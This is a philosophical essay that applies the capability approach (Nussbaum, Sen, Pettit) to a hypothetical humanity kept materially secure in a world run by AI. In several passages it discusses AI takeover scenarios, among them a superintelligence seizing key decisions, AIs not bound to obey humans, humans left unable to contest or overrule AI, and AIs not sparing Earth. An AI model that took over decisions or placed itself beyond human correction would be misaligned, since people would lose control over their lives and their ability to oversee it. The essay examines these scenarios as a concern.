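# Which central human capabilities a preserved humanity could secure in a world run by AI

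## The ten capabilities and the situation they are applied to

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people's lives go by what they are able to do and be, instead of how much they own or how satisfied they feel. The economist Amartya Sen introduced the idea in a lecture in 1979. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum built a theory of basic justice on it and listed ten central capabilities that every person needs for a life worthy of human dignity. Both had in mind countries governed by humans. One can also apply the list to a future in which AI systems run the world and humans live on comfortably.

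A man of ninety in that future might have a good house and good health, and expect to live a long while yet. AI systems grow the food and keep the streets safe. They also make all the decisions, from the site of the next dam to the rules of inheritance. Nobody is cruel to him. He can walk by the river, learn Greek or marry again. It is less clear whether he can own the house, in the sense that nobody may simply take it back. If he thinks the dam is a mistake, he can say so to anyone he likes, but it isn't obvious that anyone has to answer him. He may lack standing, a recognised status that lets a person make claims others must answer, and more food or better medicine won't give him that.

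The old man is rich when measured by resources, and he may do well when measured by satisfaction too, though Sen distrusts that measure partly because people adjust their wants to what they can expect. *Sen's Capability Approach*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that someone very ill may say, and believe, that their health is fine. Resources can also mislead. *The Capability Approach*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a village with plenty of food where a person goes hungry because they have nothing to trade for it and no legal claim to it. The old man does receive food, but it is doubtful that he has a claim to it.

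### Nussbaum's list

In paraphrase, the ten capabilities are these:

1. Life: living out "a human life of normal length" and not dying early.
2. Bodily health: good health, reproductive health included, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safe from assault, including sexual and domestic violence; chances for sexual satisfaction, and a choice about having children.
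4. Senses, imagination and thought: using the mind in a "truly human" way, which requires an education. Making and enjoying religious, literary or musical works of one's own choosing, under guarantees of free expression and worship, belongs here, and so do pleasure and the avoidance of useless pain.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving, longing, and feeling gratitude and "justified anger", without fear and anxiety stunting one's emotional growth.
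6. Practical reason: forming one's own idea of what is good and thinking critically about how to plan one's life, with liberty of conscience to protect this.
7. Affiliation, which has two halves. One is living with other people, caring about them and imagining their situation. The other is having "the social bases of self-respect and nonhumiliation", so that others treat one as a person of equal worth, whatever one's race, sex, caste or religion.
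8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and the natural world, and with concern for them.
9. Play: laughing, playing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment, also in two halves. The political half is taking part "effectively in political choices that govern one's life", with rights of participation, speech and association. The material half is holding property and seeking work on an equal basis with others, free from unwarranted searches, and doing work that uses one's reason and brings mutual recognition among fellow workers.

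Life and bodily health seem like things a generous supplier could provide, probably at little cost to an AI economy. The definitions of thought, practical reason, affiliation and control over one's environment include rights and protections. But dividing the ten into welfare and liberty would be too simple. *Human Rights and Human Capabilities* (2007), an earlier essay by Nussbaum with nearly the same list, argues that every entitlement to a capability has both material and social preconditions. Free speech, for example, requires education, which someone has to fund.

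### What "being able to" requires

A functioning is what a person actually does or is, such as eating, being in good health or, in one of Nussbaum's examples, lying peacefully in the grass. A capability is the real opportunity to choose to function in that way. In Sen's standard illustration, a person who fasts and a person who starves are equally undernourished, but the one who fasts could eat. *Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen, 2005) compares Gandhi, fasting in protest at British rule in India, with a famine victim.

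This changes what a well-meaning AI would have to achieve. Suppose it keeps the old man healthy by controlling what he eats and putting him to bed at ten. He then has the functioning, but Nussbaum thinks that is the wrong goal. For her, promoting health differs morally from promoting the capability for health, and only the second leaves people to choose how they live. She makes a few exceptions. Governments may require children to attend school, because adult capabilities depend on it, and they may not make respect optional. Imagine a state that gives every citizen a penny, treats those who pay it back with respect, and humiliates those who keep it. Nussbaum finds this unacceptable even though everyone had the choice.

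Internal capabilities are a person's developed abilities, such as a trained mind or a learned political skill. A combined capability is an internal capability together with the outside conditions that let the person choose to use it. The list requires combined capabilities. Many societies teach people to think and speak about politics but silence them when they do, so these people have only the internal capability. The internal capability can also be missing. According to Nussbaum, some Indian states open politics to everyone who wants to take part but don't give poor people the health care and education that would enable them to do so.

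A world run by AI could easily produce educated people who have no chance to use what they learned. AI tutors might give people a better political education than most senators have had, but there might be no assembly in which to use it. Nussbaum concedes that the line between internal and combined capability is blurred, because people usually acquire an ability by using it and may lose it without the chance to use it. If so, after a few generations with nothing to decide, people could lack the internal capability too, even if they still had the tutors.

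### The threshold, and why a surplus doesn't carry over

Nussbaum sets a threshold for each capability, below which a life falls short of human dignity, and holds that a just society brings every citizen above it on all ten. She doesn't ask for as much of each capability as possible, and her theory leaves open how to share out whatever lies above the threshold. She leaves the exact level to each nation's constitution, courts and democratic politics, advising only that it should be "aspirational but not utopian". Some readers find this too loose. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025), which uses the list to assess medical AI tools, remarks that it isn't clear what the threshold is. The threshold is demanding, since by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account no country yet meets it, though Nussbaum has suggested that Finland may be close. Humans under AI who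 fell short on some capabilities would therefore share that with people today, but would differ in which capabilities they lacked and whether they could do anything about it.

An adequate share of material goods may not have to be an equal one. Nussbaum doubts that dignity requires everyone to have the same kind of housing, so the fact that AI systems own nearly everything wouldn't by itself put the old man below the threshold. Political entitlements do have to be equal to be adequate, because a system that gave women half as many votes as men would insult them however well it governed. But Nussbaum compares citizens with other citizens, and a world in which no human has any say treats all humans alike, so it would meet the equality requirement in a hollow way. The objection to such a world then has to rest on the word "effectively" in the tenth item.

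Leaving the threshold to democratic politics also assumes that democratic politics exists. Without it, AI systems would presumably decide how much health or education is enough for a human being. The political half of the tenth item would then matter to the other nine as well, because it is how people decide what those nine require.

The rule with the largest consequences is that a nation can't make up for the lack of one capability with plenty of another, or with money. Nussbaum gives the example of a citizen whose government violates the religious freedom that the constitution protects. That citizen has a claim against the government even if they are "comfortable, well-fed, and secure" in every other capability that matters. The old man is in a rather similar position, except that he may have no constitution to appeal to.

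The Human Development Index, which Sen helped to design for the United Nations, gives equal weight to longevity, schooling and national income per head. A society of long-lived, well-educated and richly supplied people would score very high on it, whoever was in charge. Nussbaum's rule, by contrast, allows no total score. Extra decades of life can't make up for a missing vote, so judging the old man's world means asking what each of the ten capabilities needs and whether supply can meet that need. One clear failure leaves him below the minimum. Ratti and Graves read the theory as allowing additions to the list but no removals, because a removal would violate dignity. That may be stricter than Nussbaum, who calls the list a proposal and accepts that critics might argue successfully for removing an item.

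Nussbaum accepts that societies sometimes can't secure every capability. She holds that when two capabilities conflict, every available choice wrongs somebody, so the task is to change the conditions that caused the conflict. For example, poor parents in India kept their children out of school because they needed the wages. Kerala responded with flexible school hours and a midday meal worth more than the lost pay. Abundance might end most conflicts caused by poverty. It would not resolve a conflict between political control and health, in which AI systems made better decisions than human voters and every human vote made the clinics slightly worse. Someone who believed this was the situation could call the loss of political control a tragic choice, but Nussbaum's framework would still count it as a wrong.

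### Sen's version has no list and no threshold

Sen uses capabilities mainly to compare how well people live, and declines to set a list or a minimum level. He accepts lists drawn up for a purpose, and calls Nussbaum's very useful as a statement of minimal rights. But he objects to "one fixed and final list" that theorists settle before public discussion. One reason is that conditions change. Basic schooling and health were sensible priorities for India in 1947, and internet access has since become important too. Another is that people learn through public argument what they had overlooked, as they did when feminist economists raised the freedom from fixed family roles.

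Nussbaum's list presupposes jobs, property and elections, and humans under AI might live in a world so different that they would reasonably want another list. But Sen's alternative requires a public that reasons together and whose conclusions affect what happens, and humans under AI may not have one. A fixed list has the modest advantage that we can apply it to a world before anyone there has deliberated.

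Sen also thinks that capabilities miss a part of freedom. In his example, Natasha decides to go out for the evening. If the authorities force her to stay in, she loses an opportunity. If they order her to go out, she does what she would have done anyway, but they still violate her freedom because the process no longer lets her choose for herself. AI systems that could predict people's choices and impose them in advance would create many cases like the second. Sen concludes that a theory of justice needs principles of fair process alongside capabilities. Nussbaum's list covers some of this through practical reason and political participation, so a person whom AI systems steered perfectly towards their own preferences would probably still fall short on those two.

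### Preserved humanity and AI predominance

Preserved humanity means humans who survive with their material needs securely met in a world where AI systems hold most power and resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes its permanent form as one of three existential endpoints, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. Humans remain "numerous and materially prosperous" but have lost all meaningful influence over where civilization goes. Sienicki and Sienicki define meaningful agency as people's ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, without having to supervise every action. They write it as a number between 0 and 1, as shorthand without a calibrated scale, and acknowledge that the number leaves open how influence is distributed among people. Nussbaum's list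 is more useful for that, because she ascribes capabilities to individuals first and to groups only derivatively. Humanity's influence could be close to zero while the old man still ran his own household and chose his own religion.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, gives a reason to expect that humans will be kept well but without power. Superintelligent AIs, which would be far more capable than any human, could provide for humans with a tiny share of the available matter and energy, so even a slight regard for human welfare might be enough. A reply under the post calls this balance very fragile, because AIs that valued humans a little less would let them die out and AIs that valued them a little more would share power. This is a fair doubt about how likely the situation is, but it doesn't affect what people in it could do and be. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes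 a harsher case, in which humans struggle to afford necessities in an economy that is rich overall, and compares them to cattle that neither understand nor influence the systems that feed and house them. Secure provision would prevent the poverty, but not the lack of understanding and influence.

AI predominance is a condition in which AI systems outperform humans at nearly all tasks and make the decisions that shape the world. Outperforming humans doesn't entail making those decisions. Definitions of advanced AI mostly concern performance. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), for instance, defines "superintelligence" as capabilities beyond those of every human expert, which leaves open who makes the decisions. *On visions of a good future for humanity*, a forum essay from January 2026, argues that a superintelligence could take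 over all key decisions and would probably have a motive to. It also suggests, admittedly without proof, that even a bloodless and kindly takeover could turn out dystopian, because humans don't want to lose control. Going through the ten capabilities is one way to test how far that is true.

At the end of 2026, AI does not run the world. In January, *On visions of a good future for humanity* described AI as an obedient tool that complemented human thinking, and named three thresholds at which humans would lose control: superhuman agency, the replacement of human cognitive work, and AI that improves itself. That description quickly became dated. Sienicki and Sienicki noted in October that safety assessments now examine agents that plan, use tools and work through long tasks. They treat the permanent loss of human influence as a possibility that needs its own argument at each step, and warn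 against treating it as an established forecast.

The situation is fixed in three respects. Humans survive, they have ample provision, and AI systems are better than they are at nearly everything. Whether the AI systems must follow human instructions is open. If they must, they may settle most matters day to day while people keep the power to overrule them, which Sienicki and Sienicki would call delegation as long as that power was real. If they need not, much of what humans have could be favour-dependent, meaning that it lasts only while a more powerful party chooses to allow it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats this difference as less important because it assumes that any surviving humanity will live under superintelligent governance, whether AIs seized control or humans succeeded in giving them good values.

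It is also an open question whether humans would govern any territory. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) considers several arrangements, including peaceful coexistence with or without private property, a benevolent dictator, and a part of the Earth set aside as a playpark, zoo or Garden of Eden. People could live on such a reserve without governing it, as animals do in a zoo. If they made their own laws, the old man could vote on the dam after all, provided the river's source was inside the reserve.

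## When something provided by others counts as a capability

Almost everything the old man has comes to him through work that he neither does nor directs. That can't be all that is wrong with his situation, because people today eat bread that others baked and recover from operations that others performed, and nobody concludes that they lack the capability to eat or to be healthy. Some kinds of help leave a person free, but others arguably don't. Much of the argument about how to distinguish them took place between Sen and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who set out to defend Sen and ended up demanding more than Sen wanted.

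### Wishes that other people carry out

*Capability and Freedom* (Pettit, 2001) recounts Sen's example of an unconscious patient. The doctors believe a certain treatment would improve the chances of recovery, but they don't give it because they know the patient would refuse it. Although the patient controls nothing, Sen concludes that the patient's liberty is well served, because what happens is what the patient would have chosen. This kind of liberty is called indirect liberty.

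In *The Idea of Justice* (Sen, 2009), a patient rejects medicines developed through cruel experiments on animals, and the most effective medicine is one of them. A doctor guided by the patient's wishes would withhold it, while one guided by the patient's welfare would give it, though in most cases the two would act alike. Sen draws the same distinction for public authorities, who may eliminate an epidemic because the residents want it gone or because they judge that the residents will be better off. Sen calls the second a "worthy enough reason" but a different one. A benevolent AI could end malaria for either reason, and the residents would be equally free of it.

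When the police keep a street safe, Sen counts this as serving the liberty of people who don't want to be mugged, even though the police have all the control. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of life, in which people flourish only if they get good things through their own choices and efforts, but Pettit thinks Cohen misread him. If capability did require such effort, a humanity kept by AI would by definition lack nearly every capability on Nussbaum's list.

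The patient and the pedestrians have what Pettit calls a decisive preference, meaning one that settles what happens because it is that person's preference, and not by luck. There are several ways to have one. Somebody may follow your past instructions, or guess at your wishes knowing that you will dismiss them if they guess badly. They may satisfy a proxy whose tastes resemble yours. Or they may not think of you at all, but work under rules that you accept because you get what you want under them. You then hold your control in reserve, and would review and change the rules if the results drifted away from your wishes. People could hand almost everything over to AI under such rules and still have decisive preferences, as long as they could notice the drift and had the power to change the rules.

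### Whatever the person wants

Pettit's first condition is that the preference must be decisive regardless of its content. Take a prisoner who wants to stay in his cell. He would be kept there even if he wanted to leave, so his preference has no effect on whether he stays. Without this condition, Pettit argues, people could free themselves simply by adapting what they want, as the prisoner could by learning to like his cell. Pettit credits the point to Isaiah Berlin, and Sen accepts it.

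People also adapt without meaning to. In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash discusses Pettit's example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, lets her do nearly everything she likes. He forbids macaroons, but she can hide them in her skirts. Towards the end she tells him that he arranged everything to suit his own tastes, and that she came to share them or pretended to. Judged by how many of her wishes were satisfied, she would have seemed very free.

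An AI system that granted every request could be in Torvald's position. People who grew up with it might have learned to ask only for what it was ready to give, and a perfect record of granted requests wouldn't reveal this, because the condition concerns requests that nobody made. Wolff and de-Shalit point out in *Disadvantage* (2007) that this is a general difficulty with capabilities, since we can more or less observe what people do, but not what they could have done. Testing whether the system would grant other requests would probably require some people to ask for strange or unwise things.

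In his later book, Sen is a little less strict than Pettit. He imagines a man whose religion happens to be the one the state enforces. The man has no real choice of religion, but he can live as he wishes, and Sen thinks this is a freedom of some importance when a heretic in the same country might face the Inquisition. By that reasoning, someone who happened to love the life AI had arranged would have a freedom that a dissenter lacked, though only by luck.

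### Without anyone's favour

Pettit himself adds the second condition. He calls a preference favour-dependent if it prevails whatever you want, but only as long as the powerful people around you are well disposed, and he denies that this amounts to freedom. His argument parallels the one about the prisoner. If favour were enough, a servant whose master thwarts him at every turn could make himself free by learning to like the master, or by getting over his distaste for flattery and for hiding what he is up to. Pettit thinks people plainly don't become free this way.

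Pettit's main illustration is an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poorest subjects. He opens generous food centres, hires excellent foreign teachers, subsidises helicopters for public use and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. He is happy for people to decline any of this, so the people meet the first condition. Although they have excellent prospects of being fed, educated and healthy, Pettit holds that they lack the corresponding capabilities, because they depend on a man who is "in no way bound to continue", however likely he is to do so. In a variation, the people can improve their prospects further by fawning on the ruler and his family. Pettit expects most readers to find this repellent, though he allows that it may be better than starving.

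Preserved humanity would be much like this, with an AI in the ruler's place. The AI might have no vanity, so people might not need to flatter it, but they would still depend on its willingness to keep providing.

Cohen takes the opposite view, that whatever a person actually has counts as something they have access to, no matter how they came by it. Pettit answers that Cohen has probably overlooked cases like the oil ruler, and that few people would accept what his view implies once they saw it. Pettit's reply is more a prediction than an argument, since someone could think hard about the helicopters and the hospitals and still agree with Cohen.

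Pettit argues that guaranteeing people's health without letting them opt out would still leave them dependent on goodwill, because an agency that can stop you opting out can presumably stop you opting in as well. A ruler who can force medicine on you can also keep it from you. That seems right for human rulers, who would use the same guards for both. It is less certain for AI, since engineers might conceivably build a system that could force treatment on people but could not withhold it. Such a system would pass the test of favour, because people's health would not depend on anyone's goodwill, but it would fail the test of content, because they could not refuse treatment.

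The second condition draws on the old republican political tradition, in which a person is unfree while they live in the power of a master. Pettit calls its ideal non-domination, which means not being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, whether or not it does. Under the rival ideal, non-interference, you are free as long as nobody actually interferes with you. Pettit traces the success of non-interference to reformers such as Jeremy Bentham, who wanted the state to care about the freedom of women and servants too. By his account, the ideal let them call those people free under a kindly husband or employer, without any upheaval in the law of marriage or service.

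*Digital Domination* (2025) applies the republican ideal to AI, holding that freedom requires more than living unimpeded. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies the ideal to rule by a superintelligence. Rost argues that, by Pettit's standard, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates people who can't effectively contest what it does. To contest a decision, people must be able to tell when an interference is arbitrary, and Rost thinks this requires rulers and ruled to have roughly comparable cognitive abilities. The courts, parliaments and national experts that check the European Commission can follow what it is doing, but nobody could follow a superintelligence in that way. Rost thinks this problem calls for new political theory because better institutional design wouldn't solve it. However, Rost assumes a single AI governor and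 grants that several AI systems checking one another might change the result.

Pettit doesn't require people to be self-sufficient. Citizens of a democracy depend on their government for a great deal, and he describes three things that can force it to respect their wishes even when they do nothing. The government may fear how they would react. Activists may press it on behalf of people like them. And laws may apply to the lawmakers too, so that those who make a bad law suffer from it. All three would be weaker under AI predominance. A strike wouldn't threaten anyone who didn't need human labour, and activists would lack leverage for the same reason. A machine that set a bad standard for drinking water wouldn't suffer from it, because it doesn't drink water.

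Favour-dependence comes in degrees, and is lower the harder it is for others to impose their will. The condition therefore doesn't rule out every capability that others have the power to take away. Most armies could overthrow their government tomorrow, but it would be odd to infer that citizens vote only by the favour of the generals, since courts, colleagues and crowds would resist a general who tried. Similarly, even if an AI were strong enough to take away the old man's house, we would need to know what obstacles it would face before concluding that he keeps the house only by its favour.

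### The woman who can go out

Sen's reply to Pettit concerns a disabled woman who can't leave her house without help. He describes three cases:

1. Nobody helps her, so she stays in.
2. Volunteers always come, so she goes out whenever she wants.
3. She has well-paid servants who must obey her, so she goes out whenever she wants.

On the republican view, the woman helped by volunteers is unfree, just like the woman nobody helps. Sen thinks this overlooks the most important fact about her, that she can go out. He grants that having servants would give her a further kind of freedom, and even that slaves remain slaves if their master never goes against their wishes. But he thinks freedom has several aspects, and not depending on other people's goodwill is only one of them.

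Sen also mentions Akbar, the Mughal emperor, who decreed that nobody should suffer interference on account of religion. The decree gave effective freedom to a majority of his subjects, who had previously faced discrimination because they weren't Muslims. They could not have stopped him if he had decided otherwise. Humanity under a tolerant AI would be in much the same position, and on Sen's view would have the capability to worship as it chose for as long as the tolerance lasted.

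Pettit agrees that the oil ruler's subjects live much better than before, and only refuses to call what they have gained a capability. Sen's retelling also blurs the distinction between volunteers and helpers sent by a social security system. In his original wording, which Qizilbash quotes, the second woman relies on volunteers. By 2009 Sen had added the social security helpers, and he objected that the republican view would make social security irrelevant to anyone's freedom. But a volunteer can decide to stay at home, whereas a social security helper usually can't if the woman has a legal claim to help. Pettit wants states to guarantee social and medical security, partly so that nobody has to beg. Sen's objection therefore has force when the woman relies on volunteers, but very little when she relies on social security.

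AI systems could resemble any of these helpers. If they must obey humans, people are like the woman with servants. Sen sets aside the servants' own freedom, which would be harder to do if the servants were digital minds, meaning AI systems with interests of their own. If the AI systems are kind but under no obligation, they are like the volunteers. An AI that answered to a law that humans could enforce would be like the social security office, and people would have little to fear from a change in its mood.

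### Self-respect as a capability

Qizilbash argues that the capability approach can distinguish the woman with volunteers from the woman with servants without using Pettit's ideas. Sen considered a single capability, moving around, which both women have. But if the first woman can't respect herself while she depends on volunteers, she lacks a second capability, self-respect, which servants would allow her to have. Nussbaum's list includes the social bases of self-respect, so her version of the approach can include this loss, which Sen's comparison left out.

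The argument depends on that supposition. A cheerful woman who enjoyed the volunteers' company and thought no less of herself would be as well off as the one with servants. Pettit would presumably object that Nora was cheerful for years. Nussbaum's wording gives a partial answer, because it refers to the *bases* of self-respect, which are social conditions that can be missing even when a person feels fine. It is still unclear whether dependence on goodwill always removes those conditions, and Nussbaum has reasons to doubt it. She regards lopsided dependence as an ordinary part of human life, in infancy and old age for everyone and throughout life for some. She also worries that the burden of care can overwhelm carers, while Pettit worries more about the person receiving care, who may put up with petty interference and do anything to placate the helper.

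Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people, and professionals who work with them, in Britain and Israel. Many interviewees called complete dependence on others a great disadvantage, and Wolff and de-Shalit report that poor people often describe it as worse than extreme poverty. As a check, they also asked about an invented item, "complete independence", defined as doing exactly as one wishes without relying on anyone's help. Only a very small minority embraced it, among them a disabled young man, and one interviewee remarked that everyone is dependent to some extent. So people seem to mind depending wholly on others, but they don't seem to want to do everything alone. However, the disadvantaged people lived among others who managed better. If every human depended on AI, people could no longer compare themselves with more independent neighbours, and some of the shame might disappear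 too.

On Qizilbash's point, the old man may have the capability for health even if his doctors are the equivalent of volunteers. But relying on such doctors may mean that he lacks a separate item on the list, the social bases of self-respect. Whether he lacks them depends partly on whether anyone treats him as a person of equal worth.

Writing about care, Nussbaum warns that blind and deaf people looked naturally dependent because nobody had designed public spaces with them in mind, when a different design would have let many of them manage for themselves. If AI systems built a world to suit their own speed and convenience, humans might come to seem helpless in the same way, and the help they received would look more generous than it was.

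### Being able to count on it

A capability that might vanish next month is worth less than one that will last. Wolff and de-Shalit complain that capability theorists were so eager to stress the freedom to achieve a functioning that they neglected the freedom to sustain it. They use two of Sen's examples. In the forests on the southern edge of Bengal, very poor people live by gathering wild honey, and tigers kill fifty or more of them every year. Kedra Mia, a Muslim labourer, went to look for work in a Hindu neighbourhood of Dhaka during troubled times because his family would otherwise starve, and attackers knifed him to death. The risk these people had to run sets them apart from millions of others who are equally poor.

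Insecurity does harm even when the feared event never comes. A tenant under constant threat of eviction may keep her flat for thirty years and be anxious the whole time. She may also spend money on precautions, or put off marriage and children until things settle, which Wolff and de-Shalit call planning blight. In extreme cases people stop planning altogether, even in matters they still control. Wolff and de-Shalit's *On Fertile Functionings* reports that Nussbaum took up this idea of security and renamed it capability security, the degree to which a person can count on keeping a capability in future.

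They picture a person's situation as a bar chart with one bar for each functioning. A bar's height shows how well the person is doing and its width shows how secure that is, so a casual labourer has a thin bar for employment and a tenured professor a very wide one. They advise against multiplying height by width to get a single expected value, because a high but insecure income and a modest but safe one could come out the same even though they put people in different situations.

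Security and independence of favour don't always go together. A farmer who owns land below a volcano is at nobody's mercy but is very insecure. The oil ruler's subjects are entirely at his mercy, yet they could be secure if he is steady. A benevolent AI that didn't age, tire or lose elections might give people the most secure supply of food and medicine in history, and by Wolff and de-Shalit's measure this would count strongly for it. It wouldn't satisfy Pettit, who is concerned with dependence on another's favour rather than the probability of losing the supply. The old man's peace of mind would depend on whether he had good grounds for believing that the AI was steady. If he couldn't tell, he might suffer planning blight even though he was perfectly safe.

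### Control over a part of one's life

Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, objects to Nussbaum's tying each capability to a particular valuable functioning, such as being healthy. Begon proposes defining a capability as the opportunity to control a central domain of one's life. The capability for bodily health would then be the power to decide what state one wants one's body to be in and to bring it about, even if most people would call that state unhealthy.

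The argument starts from people whom Nussbaum's definition fits badly. An asexual person can't have the opportunity for sexual satisfaction, and may find it insulting to hear that a dignified life requires it, but they can have and value control over their sexual life. A state that follows Nussbaum might concentrate on implants that restore deaf people's hearing. Under Begon's definition, it would also owe them education in a suitable medium, interpreters and visible traffic signals, because hearing is only one of the things a person might want in that domain.

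One objection is that people will choose badly. Begon accepts that an adult could use this control to have a healthy limb removed, and considers this a merit of the view. Nussbaum is more protective. She has defended some health and safety laws, and would stop people from permanently signing away a major capability. Another objection is that we can't say which domains are central without first deciding which functionings are valuable. Begon partly agrees, but replies that a domain can contain many functionings, and that people with varied lives can revise what belongs in it.

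For humans under AI, Begon's definition sets a higher bar than Nussbaum's. If an AI offered everyone a perfect body, with the right to refuse, people would have only two options when they might want many more. To give them control in Begon's sense, the AI would have to use its skill to serve aims it thought mistaken, as a tailor does when he makes an ugly suit to a customer's order. But such control doesn't by itself rule out favour-dependence, because the oil ruler could grant his subjects control over every domain of their lives and still revoke it at will.

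### Four questions to ask of each capability

These views differ on which arrangements count as capabilities, but they point to four questions one can answer about any item on Nussbaum's list without first settling that disagreement.

1. Can resources supply it? Resources here include skilled work and knowledge, as well as goods.
2. Does it follow people's choices whatever they choose? This is Pettit's first condition, and Begon's proposal asks for a wide range of choices within it.
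3. Could a stronger party withdraw it at will? "At will" means without having to answer to anyone or overcome serious resistance. A reader who agrees with Pettit will take a yes to mean that people lack the capability. A reader who agrees with Sen will say that they have it and lack something else of value. Either reader will also want to know how long it is likely to last.
4. Does its content include equality or influence? Some items are partly defined by a person's position among others or effect on what happens. An AI could put a polling station in every village for next to nothing, but a vote that changes nothing isn't effective participation.

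Medical care is a fairly easy case because resources can supply it. Say the old man has a failing heart valve. The operation needs a surgeon, a valve, a clean room and some weeks of nursing. AI systems that outperform every human doctor could provide all of this with a small share of their resources, and they could take as long as he liked to explain the options.

It is harder to tell whether the care follows his choices, because he will most likely choose the operation that the system recommends. Cases where he wants something else are more informative. He might prefer to die at home in the spring, turn down the best drug because of how researchers tested it on animals, or ask for a treatment that the system advises against. If he fell unconscious, an AI that had known him for forty years could probably predict his wishes better than his daughter could. He would then have a high degree of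 indirect liberty, provided the AI acted on its prediction even when it would have recommended something else.

The answer to the third question depends on what the AI systems are bound to do. If humans can give them orders, or can challenge a clinic's closure in a court whose ruling the systems must obey, nobody can withdraw the care at will. If the clinics stay open only because the AI is kind, the old man is in the same position as the oil ruler's subjects. Sen would say that he can get his valve replaced, which is true and matters a great deal to him, but Pettit would say that he can get it replaced only by permission. That permission might well outlast him by a thousand years, in which case his care would be secure in Wolff and de-Shalit's sense but still depend on favour.

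The fourth question poses little difficulty for medical care, because Nussbaum's item on bodily health doesn't require the patient to be his doctor's equal or to have a say in how the hospital is run. He might want a say, and would want one badly if the system decided that a 95-year-old mind was no longer worth repairing. But that complaint would be about who makes the rules, which belongs to the political half of the tenth item.

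## Life, health and bodily integrity

The first three capabilities on Nussbaum's list, life, bodily health and bodily integrity, mostly require food, shelter, medicine and policing. An AI economy could have plenty of all these, so a preserved humanity seems to have a good chance of securing them. That chance depends on how much of the total humans get, though, and one serious proposal would give them a ten-thousandth.

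### One part in ten thousand

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine a future in which some digital minds are "super-beneficiaries", able to get far more well-being out of the same resources than any human can. They might cost very little to run, think thousands of times faster than we do, and never tire of a pleasure. A simple utilitarian would give them everything and let humanity perish once it stopped being useful. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

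- (A) Humans get 100% of resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that get far more well-being from them, or 99.99% to those digital minds and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants the largest total of well-being, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. For an ordinary human, the paper suggests, the split may be over 90% as desirable as humans getting everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much richer. Both sides therefore have reason to agree to the split in advance instead of gambling on getting everything.

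The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper doesn't explain the 90%. It suggests that Shulman and Bostrom may be relying on diminishing returns, where someone who already lives very well gains little from having more. But Bostrom had earlier suggested that people in such a future might invent new, resource-intensive ways of living extremely well, in which case the missing 99.99% could matter a lot. Because Bostrom was tentative both times, the post doesn't call this a flat contradiction.

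Nussbaum's threshold concerns whether people have enough, so what matters is how much 0.01% would buy. I don't think the 90% matters much for her purposes, because a person who would love a private moon and can't have one doesn't lack bodily health.

How resources are divided also matters. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an equal basic income for every mind, human or digital, would fall below what a human needs to survive as digital minds multiplied. The forum post replies that many welfare states pay disabled people more because they need more, and few people call this unfair to everyone else. Humans could get a larger stipend on the same grounds. That seems right while there is enough for everybody. The larger stipend would be harder to justify in a real shortage, when keeping one human alive for a month might take as many resources as running ten digital minds for a year.

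### The share in watts

Energy is only a rough proxy for resources, but it is easy to measure. The Sun emits about 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, use a rounded figure within 1% of this and calculate that Earth intercepts about 4.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. They put the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, which is 2.4 kilowatts per person, using the UN's (2024) count of 8.2 billion people. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives just over 600 exajoules for 2025, or about 2.3 kilowatts per person.

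| Supply | Per person, for 8.2 billion | Multiple of today's use | Years until back to today's level, at 1% population growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of the Sun's output | 4.7 terawatts | 1.9 billion | about 2,150 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 21 megawatts | 8,600 | about 910 |
| Today's energy use | 2.4 kilowatts | 1 | |

Under policy (C), if "resources" means the Sun's output, each person would have nearly a quarter of the power that all of humanity uses now. The sunlight that reaches Earth would alone give each person as much power as about 200 car engines running continuously at full throttle.

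People could not each use 4.7 terawatts on Earth, however. All the energy people use ends up as heat, and Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the planet's surface would reach the boiling point of water at around 22,000 times today's energy use. That is roughly 54 megawatts per person, and life would become unbearable well before then. People who stayed on Earth would have to leave nearly all of their solar share to machines or relatives off the planet.

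Farming runs short of water, soil and nutrients long before it runs short of sunlight. Clamons estimates in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* that the world's crops, managed forests and grazing land absorb about 22,000 gigawatts of sunlight, a little over a ten-thousandth of what Earth intercepts. Abundant energy makes it possible to desalinate water and make fertiliser, so these shortages look solvable. The amount of land is fixed, however, and farming already takes up some 45% of arable land, at the expense of wildlife.

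### Cheap to give, but somebody has to give it

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses the same sunlight figure in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* to argue against optimists who think superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. He points out that Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, wouldn't give someone $77 just because he has $170 billion, though $77 is the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's share is of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose a little energy by leaving a gap for Earth, and it would have no reason to accept that loss unless it cared about something on Earth.

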